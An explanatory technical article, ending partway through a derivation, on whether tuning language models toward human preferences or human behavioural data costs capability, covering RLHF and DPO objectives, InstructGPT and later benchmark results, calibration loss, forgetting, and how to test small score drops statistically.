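# Capability costs of tuning language models toward human judgements

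## Human judgements as a training target, and how a capability loss is measured

Large language models are first trained to predict text. Developers then train them to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests, and much of this training uses human judgements, such as which of two answers a person preferred. Psychologists and linguists also tune language models on human data, but they want models that reproduce the choices people make in experiments, or that track how people perceive and read.

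Researchers disagree about whether tuning language models toward human judgements lowers their performance on tests of ability, for example in mathematics, programming or factual knowledge. Early work on training from human feedback reported such losses and called them an "alignment tax". Some researchers argue that predicting people and answering correctly are different goals, so a model can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. There is also evidence that human data improves models. The disagreement arises partly because "human judgement" covers several quite different training targets, and partly because a fall of two or three points on a test can easily occur by chance.

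### From text prediction to preference tuning

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, and the model assigns the whole sequence the probability

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the training text as probable as possible. This objective favours likely text over correct text, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out.

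A base model can contain a good deal of knowledge without presenting it in usable form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base has to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It outputs the name George W. Bush, followed by scraps of web text about Florida, online gambling and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives only the name and the dates of his presidency.

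Training after the base model is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and continue next-token training on them. They normally compute the loss only on the response tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. According to Lambert, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic.

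Preference tuning comes next. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual form, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

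Here $r$ is a numerical reward. Equal rewards mean an even split between raters, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the higher-reward response, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. The reward model is a neural network $r_\phi$ whose parameters $\phi$ make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against this reward. Its objective is

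$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, a "policy" that assigns probabilities to responses. Prompts $x$ come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the model generates each response $y$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the reward $r_\phi(x,y)$ over those prompts and responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the tuned model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The positive number $\beta$ sets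 how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

The KL penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people like. Without it, Srivastava and Aggarwal explain, training can drive the model into gibberish that happens to score well. The solution of the objective shows how the penalty works:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

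where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal tuned model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

The objective has no term for correctness, so it rewards correct answers only to the extent that raters, and the reward model fitted to their judgements, favour them. The penalty applies only to prompts drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, so it does not directly protect abilities that those prompts leave unused.

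*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, DPO, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rearranging the solution above expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as $r(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)] + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log probability of a response. The loss on one pair of responses is then

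$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]}\big),$$

with $y_w$ the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs, and the loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Standard DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs, whereas RLHF generates new responses as training proceeds.

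Current recipes include much more than this. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, so it uses no human preferences. In some 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train several specialist models after SFT and then train a single model to match them. Kimi K3 drew on nine such specialists. The gap between a released model and its base model therefore reflects many stages, and preference tuning may be a small part of them.

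### Three kinds of human target

Preference tuning trains a model to produce responses that human raters approve of. A rater picks the better response and need not be able to write either one. Approval matches accuracy when raters reliably recognise a correct answer, but raters who are swayed by length or a confident tone can prefer a less accurate response.

A different target is what people themselves choose in behavioural experiments, including their mistakes. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in tasks ranging from gambles and moral dilemmas to word recognition. In one transcript, the participant is supposed to press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it is not, but presses R for "seaplane". A good model of this participant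 would have given R a fair probability, even though a good assistant doing the task would press E.

Binz and colleagues score models by negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(h_i \mid c_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the response a person actually made, $c_i$ is everything in the transcript before it, and $N$ is the number of responses. Lower is a better fit. Suppose that people get nine in ten of these word decisions right. A model that puts 99% on the correct key every time has an NLL of 0.47 (in natural logarithms), while one that puts 90% on it has an NLL of 0.33. Both models would get full marks on the word task if a tester took their likeliest answer. They differ only in how well they predict people.

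Another training target is data on perception and reading, such as people's ratings of how similar two pictures look or eye-tracking records of how long they look at a word. Researchers commonly compare reading times with a model's surprisal, which is minus the log probability the model gives a word in its context. If readers slow down where surprisal is high, the model resembles them in that respect. Such data often have no correct answer. A reading time, for example, is neither right nor wrong, so the model's ability has to be measured with a separate test.

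The meaning of "alignment" depends on the training target. In a footnote, Binz and colleagues distinguish behavioural alignment, the similarity between what models and people do, from alignment in safety research, which means compliance with human preferences and values. This difference can reverse what counts as the loss. In work on preference tuning, developers want alignment and lose some ability in getting it. But Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predict people worse than their base models do, and they call this loss of behavioural alignment a form of alignment tax. What counts as a tax also varies. The "safety tax" in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the complexity of implementing a safety technique as well as any damage to general capabilities.

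### What counts as a loss

The simplest definition of a capability change is a difference between two scores on the same test:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{tuned}} - S_{\text{base}}.$$

A negative $\Delta$ is a loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive tax means lower performance. The choice of starting point matters more. Xiao and colleagues define the alignment tax relative to the SFT model. In *CapTrack*, a framework for tracking what post-training damages, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) start from models that already had instruction tuning, because many organisations adapt such models and never work with the base model. If a base model scores 60 on a test, 66 after SFT and 64 after RLHF, the full course of tuning gained four points but the preference stage lost two. People could therefore disagree about whether "alignment" reduced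 capability only because they chose different starting points.

A loss on one test supports only the narrowest claim, since it may concern a single skill and is weak evidence about others. In one example from Thede and colleagues, training on legal text left Qwen 3 80B Next almost unchanged on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge (up 0.4%), and on a test of instruction following (up 0.7%), while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Running many tests and reporting only the one where the score fell can also mislead. If a model has not changed, twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold will still produce at least one apparent change 64% of the time. The software library in *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison a researcher runs, including those left out of the paper.

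An average capability loss depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted. A model that drops six points in factual recall and gains six in arithmetic has an average change of zero. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object to averaging even within a single test, arguing that knowing about one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They separately count the questions a model answered correctly only before post-training and those it answered correctly only afterwards.

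A Pareto frontier is the set of models that cannot improve on one of two measures without losing on the other. If tuning moves a model along the frontier, it trades some ability for, say, a better fit to human choices. If tuning leaves the model short of the frontier, some other model does at least as well on both measures and better on one, so the loss came from the tuning recipe rather than a conflict between the goals. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives an example in which the two measures are instruction following and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Giving the instruction-tuned model more weight in a merger with its base model improved instruction following and worsened calibration, but the merged models did better than a straight line between the two originals would predict.

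A base model and one tuned version give only two points, too few to locate a frontier. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) compared six checkpoints from an SFT run with six from a DPO run. It plotted the gain on a targeted value against the wider disturbance to the model's values, and found that the two methods produced different frontiers. Even a plot with many points covers only models that already exist. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, accordingly recommends measuring safety, preference fit and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

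### Testing a three-point drop

Suppose a base model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly and its tuned version answers 335, a fall from 70% to 67%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for judging whether such a difference is more than noise. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool.

If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

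$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500} + \frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{500}} \approx 0.029.$$

The drop of 0.03 is then about one standard error ($z \approx 1.0$), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 2.8. Because the interval includes zero, we can't tell from this calculation whether tuning had any effect.

But the two models answered the same questions. Most of the uncertainty in each score comes from which questions happened to be on the test, and that affects both models alike. A paired analysis takes the difference $d_i$ on each question, which is $-1$ if tuning lost the answer, $+1$ if tuning gained it and $0$ otherwise. Let 35 answers be lost and 20 gained. The mean difference is still $-0.03$, and its standard error is

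$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{500}\cdot\frac{55 - 500 \times 0.03^2}{499}} \approx 0.0148.$$

Now $z$ is about 2.0, and the interval runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a loss of 0.1. The result depends heavily on how many answers changed, which the two percentages do not reveal:

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
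| Independent samples assumed | – | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 95 | 80 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 35 | 20 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

A $z$ of 2.0 is still borderline. It corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, but an exact binomial test on the 55 changed answers gives 0.06. If answers change at this rate, a researcher would need about 950 questions with pairing, and about 3,800 without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point drop. For studies that compare more than two versions, such as base, SFT and RLHF models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to all of them together.

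The formula also assumes that questions are independent, which is often false. Some reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and some multilingual tests repeat one question in many languages. Miller found that allowing for such clusters nearly doubled the standard error on one multilingual mathematics test and tripled it on a reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which typical evaluation pipelines reported standard errors 40 to 60% too small. An error of that size would reduce the $z$ of 2.0 to between 0.8 and 1.2.

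Guessing adds changes of its own. On a test with four options, a model may guess correctly before tuning and wrongly afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such accidental losses as

$$\frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}),$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $\bar a$ is accuracy before or after tuning. In the example this comes to 3.3% of questions, so about 16 of the 35 lost answers could be lucky guesses that did not recur. The same correction removes about 16 of the 20 gains, and the net drop stays at three points. The method assumes that guesses before and after tuning are independent. A model and its tuned version share most of what they learned, so their guesses probably agree more than that, and the correction may be too large.

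### Formats, refusals and missing controls

Even with careful statistics, the difference between two scores has no clear meaning if they measure different things. Lambert warns that prompt format alone can take a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Testers also often score a base model by log-likelihood, checking which of the listed options it assigns the highest probability, but score a tuned model by exact match, which requires its written text to contain the right answer in the right form.

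Using the same format for both models can still make the comparison unfair, since the format may suit one model better. Tuned models are usually meant to be used with a chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's words from the model's. Binz and colleagues ran their main comparison without templates because every model, including the tuned ones, predicted people better that way. As a sensible check, they then repeated the test of the instruction-tuned models with templates. Using only templates would have overstated the gap.

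A base model that does not keep to the answer format gets marked wrong on questions it could have answered. This lowers the starting score, which hides losses from tuning or makes them look like gains. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few worked examples in the prompt, purely to teach the format, and still attribute much of the improvement after instruction tuning to better elicitation of what the models had already learned. Tuning can also make a model stop following the format, so it may appear to have lost knowledge that it still has. Some models that Harmon and colleagues tested after training on code replied with a number when the test required a letter, or buried the answer inside a program, and the scoring software counted these as failures.

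Refusals have the same effect. A tuned model that lost no capability but declined 21 of the 500 questions in the example, without regard to difficulty, would score about 335, which accounts for the whole three-point drop. Users might mind those refusals, and developers might have wanted some of them, but neither affects what the model can do. Thede and colleagues therefore report three groups of measures separately: what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default (including how often it refuses), and how reliably it follows instructions (including the share of its outputs that software can parse).

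A loss that survives all these checks may still have nothing to do with human judgements. Any further training changes a model's parameters, and training on a narrow set of examples can damage unrelated abilities whatever the examples contain. The remedy is control tuning, in which researchers tune a second copy of the base model by the same method, on the same amount of data, with the human signal taken out. They might shuffle the preference labels at random, or replace people's choices with answers from a key. The base score then cancels, and the effect of the human signal is

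$$(S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{base}}) - (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{base}}) = S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{control}}.$$

If tuning on human choices lowers a score by three points and control tuning lowers it by two and a half, the choices themselves account for half a point. Binz and colleagues and Harmon and colleagues mostly had to compare a released model with its base, which cannot separate the effect of the choices from the effect of tuning itself.

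## The view that training on human preferences costs capability

The oldest of the three views is that preference tuning makes a language model lose other abilities. Researchers have measured large drops on public tests after RLHF, and there is a plausible mechanism for them. Tuning may also cause some losses that don't reduce accuracy.

### From a prompt to InstructGPT

Researchers used the phrase "alignment tax" for language models before anyone had measured such a tax for preference tuning. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described a general concern that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". Their team at Anthropic tested this with a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They also tried context distillation, which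 fine-tunes a model to behave as if the prompt were present. Neither method trained the model on people's ratings.

With the prompt, smaller models wrote worse Python programs, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better ones. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distillation each lowered scores slightly at every model size, though changes of format affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues titled this part of the paper "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that more intensive methods might still reduce capability.

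Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found a loss of capability from preference tuning itself. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses and ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt. The researchers built the InstructGPT models from GPT-3, using the examples for SFT and the rankings for RLHF, with PPO (proximal policy optimization) as the reinforcement learning algorithm.

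The table gives scores for the largest versions (175 billion parameters) when the prompt included worked examples. F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF minus GPT-3 | RLHF minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions on a passage (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | −17.80 | −13.95 |
| WSC, what a pronoun refers to (%) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | −14.4 | −12.5 |
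| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | −13.35 | −8.49 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (F1) | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | −9.38 | −12.77 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | −7.49 | −8.07 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | −3.2 | +1.8 |
| SST, positive or negative (%) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| RTE, whether a conclusion follows (%) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | +9.7 | +1.1 |

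The RLHF model scored below GPT-3 on six of the eight tests. SQuADv2 has nearly 12,000 questions, so chance cannot account for a fall of almost 18 points. WSC has only 104 questions, and the RLHF model answered 15 fewer correctly than GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused part of the decline, including the whole fall on HellaSwag and over a third of the fall in translation. On DROP without worked examples, SFT lowered the score by 11.7 points and RLHF lowered it by only a further 2.7.

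The five tests with the largest falls all required the model to write its own answers, whereas HellaSwag, SST and RTE offer fixed options. Scoring by word overlap penalizes a chatty answer even when it is right. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "second largest group was 25 to 44", the answer's F1 is only 0.6. RLHF may therefore have changed how the model writes as well as what it can do, and these scores alone can't separate the two effects.

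On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same training raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 25% to 75%. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the losses by mixing pretraining text into RLHF, and their labelers preferred the final model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The researchers still considered the alignment tax important because developers might not adopt an alignment technique that makes a model noticeably weaker, and people might then use more capable, unaligned models.

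### A loss that grew with the reward

Lin, Lin and colleagues studied the tax more systematically in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), which was published in 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on a collection of chatbot conversations called ShareGPT, then tuned it on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who had released those judgements in 2022, saw a tax mainly in their smaller models.

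The main experiments used a simple form of RLHF called rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the language model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model on those 2,048 responses before starting the next round. They also ran PPO and DPO.

Lin and colleagues compared the result with the SFT model, so their tax covers only the preference stage. They tested:

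- common sense and general question answering, by accuracy on ARC, RACE and PIQA
- reading comprehension, by F1 on SQuAD and DROP
- French-to-English translation, by BLEU.

As training went on, the reward rose while performance on reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Accuracy on the common-sense tests rose at first and then fell too. A change in writing style would not easily explain that later fall, because those tests offer fixed options. The paper plots these losses but does not tabulate them. Reward and training also increased together, so the curves cannot show whether the model lost skills because it earned a higher reward or because its weights had changed more.

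Lin and colleagues then compared remedies, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, a KL penalty and replay of pretraining text. The best was also one of the simplest. Model averaging takes the weights before RLHF, $\theta_0$, and the weights after it, $\theta$, and uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

For a given reward, this method preserved more of the old skills than nearly every other method. Replay beat it only on reading comprehension, even with four times as much replayed text as preference data. A version with separate values of $\alpha$ for the early, middle and late layers did even better.

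Lin and colleagues also applied the refined version to Zephyr-7B-β, a model that other developers had trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. Because all three improved, the original Zephyr was not on the Pareto frontier, and some of its loss came from its training recipe. Lin and colleagues say their method reduces the alignment tax but does not remove it.

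### Why old skills go unprotected

The usual explanation for these losses is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns a new task. A language model's skills share many of the same weights. In each step of RLHF, the model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to raise the score. Many different shifts would raise it by about the same amount, and some of them would damage other skills, such as translation. If the batch contains no translation, the score doesn't reflect that damage, so the algorithm doesn't avoid it. If the next batch contains none either, the damage goes uncorrected and more can build up.

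A little calculus shows why larger changes are riskier. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's error on an old skill and let $\delta$ be the total change in the weights. For small changes,

$$L(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx L(\theta_0) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the error at the starting point and $H$ is its curvature. If earlier training has brought the error close to a minimum, the slope is small and the curvature is mostly upward. Most changes then make the old skill worse, and doubling the size of a change multiplies the last term by four. This would fit a tax that grows as training continues. It could also fit the common-sense scores, if early training happened to move the weights down the slope before the curvature took over, though Lin and colleagues did not test that explanation.

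The KL penalty offers limited protection because it applies only to the tuning prompts. About 57% of InstructGPT's prompts were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and over 96% of the dataset was in English. A penalty on such prompts does little to protect a model's ability to read French.

Ouyang and colleagues tested a stronger penalty on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times the default strength, it did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it cut the reward sharply. Mixing in pretraining text worked much better. This is the expected result if forgetting caused the lower scores, because training on that text penalizes the model for losing what it had learned.

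Any narrow training can cause forgetting, whether or not the reward comes from people. Forgetting is therefore stronger evidence that preference tuning can reduce capability than that human preferences cause the loss.

### Losses that accuracy does not show

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) seems at first to contradict the view that training on human preferences reduces capability. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

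The average combines gains and losses on individual exams. Scores rose by 11.6 points on a chemistry olympiad exam and by 10 on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate admissions. They fell by 6.8 points on the SAT's writing section and by 5.2 on its mathematics section. Some of these tests are short, however. The writing section had 44 questions, so a drop of 6.8 points is a difference of three answers, which is weak evidence of a lost skill.

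But accuracy measures only whether the chosen answer is right, and a model's confidence can become less reliable while its choices stay the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report as evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF damage their calibration even when accuracy improves.

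Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every group.

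The solution of the RLHF objective shows how the reward can raise calibration error without changing which answer the model picks. Suppose a base model gives one of two answers a 60% probability and the other 40%, and the more likely answer is right 60% of the time on such questions. If the reward for the more likely answer is higher by 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, preference tuning multiplies that answer's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the model's confidence to 92%. The model still picks the same answer and is right 60% of the time, but its calibration error has risen from zero to 0.32. A user who relies on the model's confidence to decide when to check an answer is worse off.

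Text prediction does not have this problem to the same degree. Its loss is "proper", meaning that a model minimizes it by assigning probabilities that match how often things happen. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared a Mistral 7B base model with two Zephyr versions, one after SFT and one after DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions, both trained with proper losses, were better calibrated. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), DPO models were also less well calibrated than corrected versions of the same models. One correction was temperature scaling, which rescales a model's confidence without changing its top answer, so at least some of the lost calibration can be recovered.

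Researchers disagree about which stage of training does the harm. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly and that RLHF afterwards did little further damage. If that holds more widely, much of the calibration loss comes from imitating example answers, before preference training begins. Test design may also contribute, because many benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which encourages developers to train models that guess confidently.

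Training on human preferences also reduces the variety of a model's answers. One way to find out whether a model is unsure is to ask it the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped those with similar content. After alignment, all ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions.

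When all ten answers to a question match, disagreement between them can't warn of an error. On those questions, Liu measured an AUROC (the chance that a method assigns more uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one) of 0.5, the same as a coin toss. This follows from the method, since matching answers always produce zero disagreement. How often the answers match is more informative. In a direct comparison, they matched on 1.0% of questions with the Qwen3-14B base model and on 28.5% with its post-trained version.

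Agreement is not always a fault, because a model that knows the answer should repeat it. The 40% figure also depends on the grouping method. It comes from Liu's main method, which compares pairs of adjacent words, while a method based on numerical representations of meaning gives 79%. The damage also varied greatly between models, with rates of 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for Tülu 3.

To find the cause, Liu tested the Zephyr models at each stage of training and found rates of 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO is responsible, but the 2.5-point increase is small compared with the 27.5 points for Qwen3, whose post-training differs in many other ways. Zephyr's developers also took their preference labels from GPT-4 rather than from people. The Zephyr results in this literature are therefore better evidence of what preference optimization can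 do than of the effects of tuning toward human judgements.

### Newer evidence from synthetic preferences and refusals

The results for InstructGPT, OpenLLaMA-3B and GPT-4 are direct evidence about training on human judgements, because people's ratings shaped the reward in each case, but they are several years old. Two newer studies found losses of up to about 30 points. Neither trained its models on human judgements, so their results are better evidence about tuning in general than about this view.

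Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 647 synthetic preference pairs about company filings. In 447 of them, the preferred response was a detailed analysis of around 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version that GPT-4o-mini had stripped of numbers and dates. The other 200 trained the model to call the right software tool. Yuan used a form of DPO with an extra term to keep the preferred responses likely. He repeated the training with eight random seeds and fixed the analysis plan before running six of them.

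| Task | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three details from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Writing a structured tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Sorting a query under one of five labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

Yuan calls the tax "graded" because the size of the loss depended heavily on the task. Format failures explain only part of the fall in sorting accuracy. At the end of training, 10.6% of the outputs did not begin with a valid label and 25.8% gave a valid but wrong one. Even if every badly formatted output had contained a correct answer, accuracy would have reached only 74%, almost 20 points below its starting level.

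On the extraction task, by contrast, an apparent collapse in accuracy was almost entirely due to formatting. Partway through training, accuracy was 62% under strict scoring, because the model had begun to write "Item 1" as "1" or the reverse. When the scorer accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%.

These results do not fully fit the simplest account of forgetting, that skills missing from the training data decline most. The preference data covered neither extraction nor sorting, but only sorting collapsed, and tool calls declined even though 200 pairs covered them. Yuan suggests that one-label answers got worse because they are the least like the long analyses that training favoured. Three tasks on one small model are too few to confirm this.

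Yuan also found that over 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap. It is still unclear whether this suppression caused the damage.

The other study concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. They compared two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning. Accuracy in the table is the average over AIME24, GPQA and MATH500, which test mathematics and science.

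| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer but more than erased the gains from its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues found that two other reasoning models also scored lower on GPQA after safety training. The smallest loss was one point, in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained on SafeChain. A related DeepSeek model generated SafeChain's text, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that training data does less damage when it resembles a model's existing outputs. That would fit with forgetting, because such data should require smaller changes to the weights.

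Researchers have since used "safety tax" in slightly different ways. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety tuning will "inevitably" cause, which assumes something that should be tested. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, so the tax is zero if performance holds steady or improves. The second definition is more useful for testing whether a tax exists.

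Huang and colleagues trained on refusals with the ordinary next-word objective, without asking anyone which response they preferred. DirectRefusal also taught models both to refuse harmful requests and to think very briefly, and brief thinking could by itself severely reduce a model's mathematical ability. But it may not explain the whole loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability. Training a model for comparison on 1,000 harmless questions, answered after the same short reasoning, would show how much of the 31-point loss came from learning to refuse.

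## The view that predicting people and answering correctly are different goals

Catastrophic forgetting can damage a model whatever its training examples contain. There is a separate argument that training on human data in particular would make a model less capable, even when training goes perfectly. To predict people well, a model has to give their mistakes probabilities that match how often people make them, even though a model that answers correctly should give those mistakes almost no probability.

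The argument is arithmetically sound. Its practical importance depends on how a model turns probabilities into answers and on how often most people are wrong. The evidence, mainly from reading times and psychology experiments, is less clear-cut than the argument.

### A question that 60% of people get right

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that 60% of people choose the right one. A model with no information about who is answering predicts people best by giving the right answer a probability of 60%. Its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

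$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.67.$$

A model that is 99% sure of the right answer scores much worse:

$$-(0.6\ln 0.99 + 0.4\ln 0.01) \approx 1.85.$$

Almost all of this loss comes from the people who got the question wrong, each of whom adds 4.6 to the total before averaging. A model that gave each answer 50% would have an NLL of 0.69, a better score than that of the model that put nearly all its probability on the correct answer.

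More generally, let $p$ be the share of people who answer correctly and $q$ the probability that the model gives the right answer. Then

$$\mathrm{NLL}(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q].$$

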